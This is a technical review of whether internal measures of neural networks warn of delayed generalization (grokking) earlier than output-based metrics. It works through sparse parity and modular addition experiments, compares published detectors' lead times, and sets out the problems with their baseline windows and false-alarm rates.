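By the time the relevant weight has doubled, the correlation has grown almost thirteenfold, though accuracy would still look like chance on a test of a few thousand questions. The correlation depends only on *w*, so a large enough test would show as much about training progress as the weight does. In this example, the internal measure requires no new examples because the weights already hold the accumulated effect of every training example. An observer relying on outputs would need several million labeled examples to follow the change from the start.

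### When the label correlation is zero

In other networks, the internal measure can reveal progress that the correlation with the label misses at any sample size. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyzed a two-layer ReLU network after the first phase of training, when the first layer has begun to favor the relevant coordinates. They show that its output is then mostly a weighted sum of single coordinates and products of larger odd numbers of coordinates. If *k* is even, none of these terms correlates with the label. So in the idealized case, the network has found the right coordinates but its answers are exactly at chance, and testing on more labeled examples would not reveal the progress.

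A different measure of the same outputs would work. Without labels or knowledge of which coordinates matter, the observer can correlate the output with each input coordinate separately and look for the ones that stand out. According to the theory, the correlation with each relevant coordinate is at least on the order of 1/*k*, so about *k*² inputs would be enough, apart from a logarithmic factor. That is far fewer inputs than the label correlation in the table needs, which weakens the case for looking inside the network. The observer does have to guess that single coordinates are worth checking, much as the weight-movement measure depends on each weight belonging to one input.

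In practice, this signal may not come early. Panigrahi and colleagues trained a network with 50,000 hidden neurons on a parity of 6 coordinates out of 100. Its accuracy began to climb at about 9.7 million steps and finished climbing at about 10.8 million. The single-coordinate correlations were strong during the climb and then faded. Comparing when these correlations and the weights first rose above noise would show how much lead time the internal measure adds, but the experiment was instead designed to find good checkpoints for teaching smaller networks.

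### Later work on parity and other plateaus

Output measures do better on parity tasks that allow partial success. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, Ma (2026) trained transformers to give the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on along a string. Ma tracked block accuracy, which requires an exact match over the whole string, along with the confidence of the outputs and their truth alignment (the average agreement between the graded outputs and the correct signs). Confidence and truth alignment both showed progress before block accuracy crossed its threshold. The short parities are easier, so the network can learn them first and get partial credit, which sparse parity never gives.

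Parity experiments also show how much averaging smooths out separate jumps. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), a network learned many sparse parities, some of which appeared more often in training than others. The test loss on each parity fell sharply at its own time, but the weighted average of these losses fell over a period 22.6 times as long as the typical single drop.

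In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) compared internal measures with the test loss on a simpler task, deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even. They adapted the measures from earlier work on parity and modular addition, and the internal measures' lead over the test loss mostly disappeared. The loss computed from only the components that matter to the final solution began to fall about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before the ordinary test loss. That lead is very short, since in one run the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. The movement of the parameters leveled off early in training, and a measure of how much the network had amplified useful features changed at about the same time as the test loss.

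Lin and Wang found a much earlier change by briefly raising or lowering weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, in copies of one training run. They recorded how much sooner or later each copy generalized. Early in the run, the effects followed no consistent order. From about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, while accuracy was still at chance, larger increases began to speed up generalization more and larger decreases began to delay it more. The pattern also appeared in 24 runs on sparse parity. But the method can't serve as a live warning, because each effect can be measured only after the altered copy has generalized, and mapping this one run took 3,310 copies. Lin and Wang also analyzed only runs that showed grokking, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

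A similar loss plateau on another task shows why the choice of behavioral metric matters. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to add neighboring numbers in a list and keep the remainder after division by 17. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention going to the correct inputs rose noticeably. Strengthening that attention shortened the plateau, which is good evidence that it mattered. Over the same steps, the model also became less likely to give the same output twice in a row. Unlike the attention measure, counting repeats doesn't require knowing which inputs are correct, only the model's outputs.

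Nobody seems to have compared the internal and output measures on sparse parity at matched false-alarm rates. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which trains transformers and simpler networks on noisy parities, still lists measuring the Fourier gap as future work. A fair test would include runs with random labels, where the weights also change but there is no parity to find. It would also state how many examples the output measures can use.

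## Modular addition: a circuit that forms while test loss looks flat

In sparse parity, a network that has found most of the answer still performs at chance, so its loss barely improves. In modular addition, by contrast, a network first memorizes its training examples, which makes it confidently wrong on unseen ones, and then slowly builds a general method. The loss on unseen examples starts far above chance level, so it has plenty of room to fall. Yet in the best-known experiment it looked flat for about 8,000 epochs, while measures based on the network's mechanism were already changing.

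### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of arithmetic operations. One table covered division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. They trained a network on half of the entries, presenting each number as an arbitrary symbol, and tested it on the rest. It got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out entries barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000.

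Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking. The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of a table of permutations, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the training budget, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

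The held-out loss was a poor early warning in the division experiment. It rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, so someone watching it would have concluded that training was making the network worse. It began to fall at about the time accuracy rose above chance. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and a network that has memorized its training data makes many of them on new data.

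Grokking depends on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They trace it to the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, training loss is L-shaped and test loss is U-shaped, so a network with large weights can fit its training data long before its weights reach the range where it generalizes. Gu and colleagues later produced grokking in ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on a task that combined image recognition with addition. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 100 epochs, but test accuracy stayed between 30% and 40% for about 2,800 epochs before climbing to 100%.

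### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that had grokked addition modulo 113, in which 60 + 80 gives 27. The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons. They trained it with strong weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each step used all the training pairs, so one epoch was one step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

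The network learned to add by rotating around a circle. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, it represents the inputs *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113. Adding two angles wraps around the circle just as modular addition wraps around at 113. The attention and neuron layers multiply these sines and cosines and combine the products through identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The output layer then gives each possible answer *c* a logit proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when *c* is the right answer.

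A single frequency does not separate the answers well. At *k* = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two waves separates it clearly from the right answer. The network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same method with three or four mostly different frequencies each.

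The evidence for this account is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with that sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so most of what the sum left out was noise that slightly worsened the network's predictions.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then measured how much earlier checkpoints relied on this circuit. For each possible answer, the logits on all 113 × 113 input pairs form a grid, and a two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves. The restricted loss uses only the constant term and the waves that the circuit uses at the key frequencies. It is low when the circuit could solve the task alone. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs after removing the key-frequency waves. It stays low while the network relies on memorization,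 which is spread across many frequencies, and rises as the network starts to depend on the circuit.

The measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

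The sudden improvement came during cleanup, when the circuit was already in place and weight decay removed the remains of the memorized solution. The excluded loss changed direction near epoch 1,400, about 8,000 epochs before the test loss did near epoch 9,400. This lead is harder to dismiss than a lead over accuracy, because test loss is continuous.

Two other measures in the same study, both computed directly from the weights, are less convincing as warnings. The first, which tracked how far the weights had concentrated on a few frequencies, rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping. The second, the sum of the squared weights, started to fall during circuit formation, but this does not happen on every task. In Lin and Wang's runs on matching odd and even numbers, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its initial plateau value until the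 network generalized.

### Output measures designed with inside knowledge

The restricted and excluded losses, two of the progress measures for grokking, are behavioral metrics, even though they came out of a study of the network's internals. Barez and colleagues describe the progress measures as "defined on model internals", which is the usual way to present them, but both losses can be computed from the logits for every input pair, without reading any weights or activations. The output probabilities would do just as well. For a given pair, the log-probabilities differ from the logits by the same amount for all 113 answers. That amount is still the same for all the answers after the Fourier filter, so the softmax cancels it.

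Nanda and colleagues used the weights to find the key frequencies, but an observer could find them without the weights. In the finished network, a Fourier transform of the logits has only 20 large components, all at the five key frequencies. They also describe a variant that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies. It computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the highest, and they report that its curves look broadly similar.

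The observer does need to know to look for waves, an idea that came from studying the network's internals. Once the mechanism is published, an outside evaluator who can query the model but not inspect its internals could use the same early warning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that interpretability can lead to better behavioral metrics, but the lead of these two measures is not evidence that the weights or activations held information missing from the outputs.

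One advantage of these measures over the test loss is that they don't need the right answers to the test pairs. The excluded loss is scored on training pairs, though *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) points out that it technically depends on test data too, because fitting the waves uses the network's outputs on every pair. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) reanalyzes saved checkpoints from a run with the same settings and finds that the loss from the key-frequency waves was the same on the training pairs as on all pairs. The restricted loss could therefore be scored on training pairs as well.

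Both measures use a complete table of inputs, which is impractical for larger tasks. Nanda and Lieberum also produced grokking on five-digit addition, using 700 training examples, but there are 10 billion possible pairs, too many to run a network on. A language model has far more possible inputs, and there is no natural grid to arrange them in.

### What a flat test loss can hide

A simple example shows how the test loss should change while a circuit forms. Suppose that on one unseen pair, memorization adds 20 to the logit of a wrong answer, the forming circuit adds *g* to the logit of the right answer, and the other 111 logits are zero. The loss is ln(e^g + e^20 + 111) − g, which is very close to 20 − g until *g* approaches 20. Removing the memorized part gives the restricted loss, ln(e^g + 112) − g. The table also gives the height of the test loss on a logarithmic axis from 10⁻⁷ to 100,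 about the range needed to plot the whole run.

| Circuit's contribution *g* | Test loss | Height on log axis | Restricted loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 92% | 4.7 | wrong |
| 5 | 15.0 | 91% | 0.56 | wrong |
| 10 | 10.0 | 89% | 0.005 | wrong |
| 15 | 5.0 | 86% | 0.00003 | wrong |
| 19 | 1.3 | 79% | 0.0000006 | wrong |
| 21 | 0.3 | 72% | 0.00000009 | right |

The test loss halves as *g* goes from 0 to 10, while accuracy stays at zero. That fall would be an obvious early warning on a linear axis, but it covers only 3% of the height of the logarithmic axis and is easy to miss. The restricted loss falls by a factor of almost 1,000, which stands out on a logarithmic plot. Both losses start falling as soon as *g* increases, so some of the restricted loss's apparent lead could come from the choice of axis.

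The axes in question are logarithmic. Balcells replotted the run with code, written mostly by Nanda, that plots the loss this way. Balcells also found that during the sudden improvement, the test loss was between 10,000 and 100,000 times the loss from the key-frequency waves alone. The example reproduces this, with a ratio in that range when *g* is between about 12 and 15.

But the example's main prediction does not seem to hold. Balcells describes the test loss before the drop as "essentially unchanged (or even slightly worse)", and a logarithmic axis cannot make a falling loss look like a rising one. The most likely explanation is that memorization did not stay fixed at 20. If the wrong answer's logit grows as fast as the right one's, the loss stays at 20 however strong the circuit becomes. The circuit may also have contributed little on unseen pairs until late in training. The checkpoints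 are public, so anyone could check how flat the test loss was by printing its values at epochs 1,400, 5,000 and 9,000.

The word "flat" also needs a numerical definition. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) defines the variation of a loss over a stretch of training as its highest value divided by its lowest, minus one. If the variation is at most 0.1, the stretch is a 10% plateau. The paper applies this test to the training loss, but the same test would work for the test loss. In the example, a fall from 20 to 10 is a variation of 100%. If memorization stayed fixed, a 10% plateau would allow *g* to grow only to about 1.8.

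Even a test loss that passed this check could hide progress visible in the outputs. The loss depends mainly on the gap between the logits of the right answer and the strongest wrong one, so growth in both can cancel out. An alternative score is the log-probability of the right answer minus the average log-probability of all 113 answers, averaged over the test pairs. In the example, this score rises from −0.2 to 9.7 as *g* goes from 0 to 10. If the wrong logit climbs from 20 to 30 at the same time, the test loss doesn't change, but the score still reaches 9.6.

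Computing this score requires the right answers to the test pairs, but no knowledge of frequencies or circuits. It would work on the real network as long as the errors memorization causes on unseen pairs are spread roughly at random over the possible answers, since they would then largely average out over almost 9,000 test pairs. The score might have started to rise as early as the restricted loss started to fall. The 8,000-epoch lead was measured against the test loss, and a better behavioral metric could shorten it considerably.

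### No forecast of when

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the transition will happen. They also stress that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the measures apply only to small networks on one task. Several general-purpose detectors are designed to avoid that last limit.

The additional runs show why the timing of generalization is hard to predict. All five networks finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400 but generalized at different times. An alarm triggered by the start of circuit formation would therefore go off at about the same epoch in every run, so it couldn't distinguish a network that will generalize soon from one that will take much longer. A forecast would have to use the measure's level or rate of change, and it would have to be tested on new runs.

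Knowing the key frequencies only after training is a smaller problem, because the variant that checks all 56 frequencies doesn't require knowing which ones are key. Identifying them during training would have meant waiting. Balcells found that two were visible as small peaks in the network's input embeddings by epoch 200, but the full set appeared only by epoch 7,000, about 2,000 epochs before the test loss began to drop.

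The false-alarm rate is almost entirely unknown. Nanda and colleagues show the excluded loss for one run without weight decay. That network never generalized and its excluded loss never rose, so there was no false alarm. But one such run is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 95%. They had other networks that failed to generalize and could have served as controls. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs had not generalized after 40,000 epochs, and networks trained on addition modulo 53 with the usual weight decay did not generalize either.

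Runs with too little data to generalize would be an especially good test. Barez and colleagues describe an explanation of grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, in which weight decay favors whichever fits the training data with smaller weights. The memorizing circuit has to grow with each added example and the generalizing one does not, so weight decay favors memorization below some amount of data. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has already generalized goes back to memorizing when it is trained further on a smaller dataset. If a partial generalizing circuit can form in a network that has too little data to complete it, the excluded loss could rise without the network ever generalizing.

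### Revisions since 2025

Gu and colleagues argue that earlier progress measures worked because they indirectly tracked something simpler, the spacing of the numbers' embeddings. In their account, weight decay pushes the embeddings toward an even spacing, and periodic waves are one sign of that. They propose measuring the spacing directly, as the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers. This measure is strictly internal because it comes from the weights. For addition modulo 47, 97, 211 and 379, its curve followed the test loss almost exactly. Gu and colleagues count this as a success because it lets them follow the test loss without test data, but the measure fails as an early warning because it doesn't change before the test loss does.

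A network with even spacing can also fail to generalize. Gu and colleagues show that the arrangement of the training pairs limits its accuracy. When they used 97 numbers and trained on a random 30% of the pairs, test accuracy reached 100%. It peaked at 57% when they removed a block of about 60 by 60 pairs from the table before drawing the training set, and at 33% when they removed a strip about 60 rows deep. In transformers with more layers, the spacing measure kept falling while test accuracy swung up and down.

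How far the restricted loss leads also depends on the task, since its lead was very short in Lin and Wang's runs.

The best recent case for an internal measure comes from Kumar and Sankaranarayanan. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, and decided before starting the runs to examine steps 4,500 to 12,000. In every run, the training loss varied by less than 8% over those steps and training accuracy stayed at 100%, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. A flat training loss means only that the average log-probability of the right answers on the training pairs is nearly constant, so the network's features and its answers to other pairs can still change by any amount. In a one-block transformer, the training loss even rose as test accuracy approached 100%.

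Their warning signal was a new output layer, fitted to the hidden activations on the training pairs only and never installed in the network. It reached 90% accuracy on the test pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did. The comparison is fair in that both accuracies had to cross the same threshold. The method also uses real activations and doesn't depend on knowing about frequencies, so it avoids the main objections to the restricted and excluded losses. However, the networks were trained with an unusual algorithm that takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, which keeps the weights moving on a plateau. The lead is also measured against test accuracy, and test loss may have started to fall before accuracy rose. Computing the test loss takes the same labeled test pairs as scoring the new output layer.

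## Grokking detectors tested for false alarms and against the loss curve

The restricted and excluded losses work only when someone already knows how the network solves its task. Several papers test more general detectors of grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tracks how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how tightly a network groups inputs that have the same answer. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) looks for irregular changes in the probabilities a network gives to right answers. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) tests many measures of weights and gradients as alarms, including how closely the weights resemble waves.

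| Detector | Alarm threshold | Test accuracy that counts as generalization | Lead in steps | Alarms in runs that did not generalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of training steps (Xu) | 10 times the early value | 98%, three times in a row | 200 to 112,000 | not reported |
| Grouping of inputs (Golwala) | 2.5 times the value at step 3,000 | 95% | 950 on average | no such runs |
| Irregular probabilities (Wang and colleagues) | 10 times baseline, in two windows in a row | 99% | median 1,068 | 6 of 12 |
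| Wave-like weights (Mehendale and Chopra) | 3 standard deviations above baseline | 95% | median 1,000 to 10,000 | 12 of 12 |

The lead times in the table aren't comparable across detectors, because the papers use different tasks, baselines and definitions of generalization. None of the four papers reports when an alarm based on the ordinary test loss would have fired.

### An alarm near the start of training

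What Xu calls the commutator defect measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. From its current weights, the network takes one step on a small batch of examples and then another on a second batch. It then returns to the starting weights and trains on the same two batches in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the two step lengths. If the gradients were the same everywhere nearby, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero. A large defect means that one step changes the gradient for the next, which happens where the loss surface is strongly curved.

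Xu had already studied the defect in modular arithmetic and then applied it to two other tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it outputs how many parentheses are open at each point in a string, after training on only 50 strings. The alarm fires when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of its first three measurements. It fired before generalization in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalized and in all 15 Dyck runs that did. It never fired in the remaining SCAN run. In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm fired at step 3,000 and the network generalized at step 115,000, a lead of 112,000 steps, or 97% of the time to generalization.

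Such a long lead mostly shows that the alarm fires near the start of training. Across the 11 SCAN runs, it fired between steps 700 and 3,000, while generalization came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. In three Dyck runs with the same learning rate, it always fired at step 200, but the networks generalized at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In three other Dyck runs with a lower learning rate, the run with the earliest alarm was the last to generalize. Someone who saw the alarm could not tell whether generalization was a few hundred steps away or tens of thousands.

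The power law that Xu argues the lead follows is not evidence that the defect tracks how close a network is to generalizing, because an alarm that always fires at the same step produces a similar result. On SCAN, the lead grows in proportion to the time to generalization raised to the power 1.18, with an R² of 0.990 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). Xu treats an exponent above 1 as a general property of grokking, but a fixed alarm also produces one. If the alarm fires at step *c* and the network generalizes at step *t*, the lead is *t* − *c*, so raising *t* by 1% raises the lead by more than 1%. On the same 11 SCAN runs, an alarm fixed at step 1,000 gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985.

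A second measure in the same paper also peaked at a fixed step for each task, regardless of when the network reached high test accuracy. It records how much the product of two weight matrices in an attention layer depends on the order of multiplication. In all three Dyck runs that Xu examined, it peaked at step 600, although the networks reached 95% test accuracy at steps ranging from 600 to 1,400. In all three SCAN runs, it peaked at step 1,500, although the networks reached 95% at steps ranging from 2,500 to 4,000.

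The stricter definition of generalization lengthens the lead further. For those six runs, Xu gives both the first step with 95% test accuracy and the first of three consecutive tests at 98%. Using the 95% threshold instead cuts the commutator defect's average lead from about 4,700 steps to 800 on Dyck, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN. A SCAN output also counts as correct only when the whole sequence of actions is right, so accuracy can hide gradual progress, just as exact match can on arithmetic.

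Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this seems to mean that none of the controls generalized, not that the alarm never fired in them. Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic suggest that it would fire, since the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never generalized, well past the tenfold threshold. Only the requirement that the defect also exceed 20 could have prevented the alarm.

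Xu's interventions are better evidence that the geometry behind the defect matters. Suppressing the part of each gradient outside the main directions of training delayed or prevented generalization on all three tasks. Adding noise or a one-time push to strengthen the effect sped up generalization on Dyck, had mixed results on SCAN and made no difference on modular arithmetic. But even a necessary condition for generalization can be a poor warning sign if it appears early in nearly every run, including runs that never generalize.

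### A lead measured to the end of the climb

Golwala's detector responds to a change closer to generalization. It takes the activations just before the output layer for up to 1,500 test inputs and groups them by correct answer. It divides the average squared distance between group centers by the average squared distance of each activation vector from its own group's center. This inter/intra-class distance ratio rises when activations for the same answer move closer together or the groups move apart. The alarm fires when the ratio passes 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a multiple that Golwala chose on one separate run and kept fixed.

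On multiplication modulo 97, the alarm fired 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy reached 95% in all eight runs. This lead is more consistent than the commutator defect's. The alarm fired at different steps in different runs, so it doesn't just reflect elapsed training time. For comparison, Golwala tested an alarm based on the overall size of the weights, which fired an average of 450 steps after generalization.

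In another experiment, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the distance-ratio alarm in five runs. It was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, compared with about 1% for guessing. An alarm set at 5% test accuracy would therefore have fired at most 200 steps later in every run. The distance-ratio alarm came an average of 980 steps before 95% accuracy, so at least 780 steps of that lead came from comparing the first sign of the internal change with the end of the climb in accuracy.

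The test loss might have removed the rest of the lead. Computing the distance ratio already requires a forward pass on test inputs and access to their correct answers, so the loss would take almost no extra compute. One could also compute the same ratio from the logits, which would make it a behavioral metric. The logits are a linear function of the activations that Golwala uses, so much of the grouping should be visible in them too.

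The fixed baseline also limits how early the detector can warn. With 40% of the number pairs in the training set instead of the usual 30%, the network generalized at step 3,000, when Golwala took the baseline reading, and the alarm followed 500 steps later. With 50%, the alarm and generalization both came at step 3,100. Neither run could have produced an early warning, because the first reading after the baseline came at step 3,100. Golwala suggests that with plenty of data the internal change and generalization happen almost together, which may also be true.

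The longest lead, 14,800 steps, came from a single network that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The alarm based on the size of the weights also came early there, by 12,600 steps, although it had come late in every run on modular arithmetic. The long lead may therefore be due more to this network's slow generalization than to the distance ratio.

Golwala did not include control runs in which generalization never happens, but one intervention shows that the alarm doesn't guarantee generalization. When Golwala cut the learning rate tenfold at the alarm, two of three networks failed to reach 95% accuracy by step 20,000. Cutting weight decay instead of the learning rate delayed generalization from about step 5,600 to step 16,300 on average. Golwala takes these effects on timing as a sign that the ratio tracks a condition for generalization. But learning rate and weight decay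 affect grokking whenever they change, so the experiment would have needed to make the same changes at other times to support that claim.

Wang and colleagues tested their own detector by halving the learning rate when its alarm fired and comparing the results with halving it at a fixed or random step. Acting on the alarm gave no reliable speedup over either control, and one in ten of the alarm-triggered runs failed to generalize.

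### A detector built from output probabilities

By the definitions used here, Wang and colleagues' detector is a behavioral metric, because it uses only the probabilities a network assigns to correct answers. They choose 100 training examples and, at every other step, record the log-probability of each one's correct answer. Then they reduce the 100 values to 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Unlike the average loss, the quantiles show whether the examples improve together or some move differently from the rest.

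The method next tests how regularly the quantiles change. Within each window of 500 steps, it fits a linear rule that predicts the next set of quantiles from the recent ones, and keeps the rule's ten leading patterns. Each pattern grows, decays or oscillates at a fixed rate. The method then runs the rule forward from the start of the window and compares the result with the observed quantiles. The residual is the size of the error divided by the size of the data. It is near zero when the network's outputs drift smoothly and higher when they change in ways the rule can't reproduce.

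The residual does seem to identify sensitive periods of training. In networks that generalized, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights disturbed accuracy about three times as much in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones. But a high residual isn't specific to generalization. On average, it peaked about 1,000 steps after the networks generalized, and it peaked higher in runs without weight decay, which did not generalize in the time allowed.

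The main test used transformers learning addition modulo 97. Within the 6,000-step limit, five runs reached 99% test accuracy and 12 did not. The alarm fired before generalization in four of the five, and it also fired in six of the 12. For the four early alarms, the median lead was 1,068 steps, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426. In the fifth run, the alarm fired after generalization, and the median lead across all five runs was 574 steps.

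Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more runs. An alarm that fires as soon as the residual passes five times its baseline caught all five runs, with a median lead of 1,774 steps, but it also fired in 11 of the 12 others. At 20 times the baseline, it fired in only three of the 12 but caught two of the five.

These results come from one set of random seeds. On a second set, with five runs that generalized and 11 that did not, the original rule never fired. Across both sets, it gave an early warning in 4 of 10 runs that generalized and a false alarm in 6 of 23 that did not, a difference that chance could easily produce. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the second set does not support their choice of threshold.

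They also report an AUROC of 0.93 on the first set, but AUROC doesn't measure whether an alarm arrives in time. With a different scoring method and a partly different group of 22 runs, the highest residual in each run had an AUROC of only 0.41, worse than guessing, while the total size of the weights reached 0.98. Weight decay probably explains much of the 0.98. The researchers varied it between runs, and mainly the runs with strong weight decay generalized within 6,000 steps. Because weight decay shrinks the weights, their size partly reflects the setting the researchers chose before training.

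The time limit also affects what counts as a false alarm. Without weight decay, some of these networks generalize only after more than 500,000 steps. An alarm in such a run could be a very early warning rather than a mistake, though one that early would have little practical value.

The method can also analyze quantities other than log-probabilities, which allows a limited comparison of outputs with activations. In four runs that generalized, the alarm based on log-probabilities fired in all four, in two of them before generalization. The alarm based on logits fired in three runs, always too late, and the one based on hidden states (the activations inside the network) never fired. Wang and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that hidden states contain less information. Their method is designed for a single number per example, but the hidden-state version had to track about 1,900 numbers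 over time. A 500-step window contains only 250 recordings, too few to determine a linear rule of that size.

They also compared the residual with an internal measure, the total size of the weights. They set both thresholds to produce false alarms in half of the runs on the second set of seeds. The residual then gave an early warning in three of four new runs that generalized, with a median lead of 274 steps, while the alarm based on weight size fired in none of them. This favors the behavioral metric, but four runs are very few, and the false-alarm rates may have differed on the new runs.

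The training loss on the 100 examples would have been a simpler baseline, available from the same data. Wang and colleagues don't report how early an alarm would have fired based on the level of that loss or its step-to-step fluctuations. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the quantiles and the linear rule add anything.

### False alarms from baseline windows

Mehendale and Chopra show how a detector can appear to give thousands of steps of warning when it only reflects the passage of time. They measured how close each unit's weights are to a single wave, the pattern that networks tend to learn for modular addition. Their score is 0.5 for a perfect wave and about 0.02 to 0.03 for weights with no structure. The alarm fires when the score rises more than three standard deviations above its mean in a baseline window at the start of training.

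The alarm was tested on 15 single-hidden-layer networks, which generalized at about step 12,600. Five control networks trained on randomly shuffled answers, so they had no rule to discover.

| Length of baseline window | Early alarms | Median lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 steps | 15 of 15 | 10,000 steps | 5 of 5 |
| 5,000 steps | 15 of 15 | 7,500 steps | 5 of 5 |
| 10,000 steps | 15 of 15 | 2,500 steps | 5 of 5 |

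The window and the lead add up to about 12,500 steps in every row. The alarm almost always fired at the first reading after the window ended, so the length of the window determined the lead.

Any steadily rising quantity can produce this result. Suppose a measure rises in a straight line from the start of training, without noise. Over the first *W* steps, its mean equals its value at step *W*/2, and its standard deviation equals the amount it rises in *W*/√12 steps. It therefore passes the mean plus three standard deviations at step *W* × (1/2 + 3/√12), or about 1.37*W*. The slope cancels out, so the alarm fires at the same step however fast the measure rises. If the measure grows with the square of time, the alarm fires sooner, at about 1.11*W*. The bearings that seemed to give warning as soon as their healthy reference period ended may have had a similar problem.

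One of the alternative detectors in Golwala's experiments tracked a running average of the gradient and fired when the average fell below half its value at step 3,000. In three of the eight main runs, it fired at step 3,100, the first reading after the baseline, and seemed to lead by about 2,000 steps. In the other five, it fired 300 to 6,500 steps too late.

An alarm that fires a short while after the baseline window ends may still not be specific to generalization. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the wave score usually crossed its threshold some time after the shorter windows ended, and always before generalization. But it also crossed it in all seven transformers that memorized their training data without generalizing.

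Of the 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold tested on the networks with one hidden layer, only one gave an early warning in all 15 runs and no alarm in the five controls. It used gradient size, a 5,000-step window and a threshold of three standard deviations, and its median lead was 2,500 steps. With a 2,500-step window, the same measure raised an alarm in all five controls. With a 10,000-step window, it gave an early warning in only three of the 15 runs and raised an alarm in three controls.

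Mehendale and Chopra call this result exploratory because one success in 63 attempts could be luck. Having no false alarms in five controls is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 45%. The networks also all generalized at nearly the same time (standard deviation about 300 steps), so an alarm that always went off at step 10,000 would have given about the same lead, although it would also have gone off in all five controls. The result is therefore weak evidence that the gradient predicts when a network will generalize. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers would be a harder test because they generalized anywhere from step 6,500 to 21,000, but the published alarm results for the transformers don't include the size of the gradient.

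In the transformers, the restricted loss's lead depended heavily on which level of test accuracy it was measured against. On average, the restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, but accuracy was already at 16% about 1,000 steps before that halfway point.

### Internal changes that come too late

Other internal measures separate networks that generalize from those that don't, but they change too late to give a warning. Mehendale and Chopra tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices, roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. In the 29 transformers that generalized, the effective rank of one main matrix fell by about 60% after step 4,000. In the seven that only memorized, it fell by 15% to 23%. This separates the two groups much more clearly than the wave score does, but the steepest part of the fall came about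 900 steps after the network reached 95% test accuracy.

In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) found an even longer delay in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers. In simple networks trained on modular arithmetic, the effective rank of the embeddings kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after generalization. Truong contrasts this with a study by Sivasankar, in which a measure of synchronization between the network's Fourier circuits led generalization by about 1,700 steps on average. Someone watching a new training run would have to know in advance which of these quantities to follow.

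The order can also depend on the network's design. In a transformer without normalization, 87% of the fall in the embeddings' effective rank had happened by the time the network generalized. When Truong added LayerNorm, a common component that rescales activations, and changed nothing else, the share dropped to 25%. A detector calibrated on one design could therefore lose its lead time on another, even if both learn the same task.

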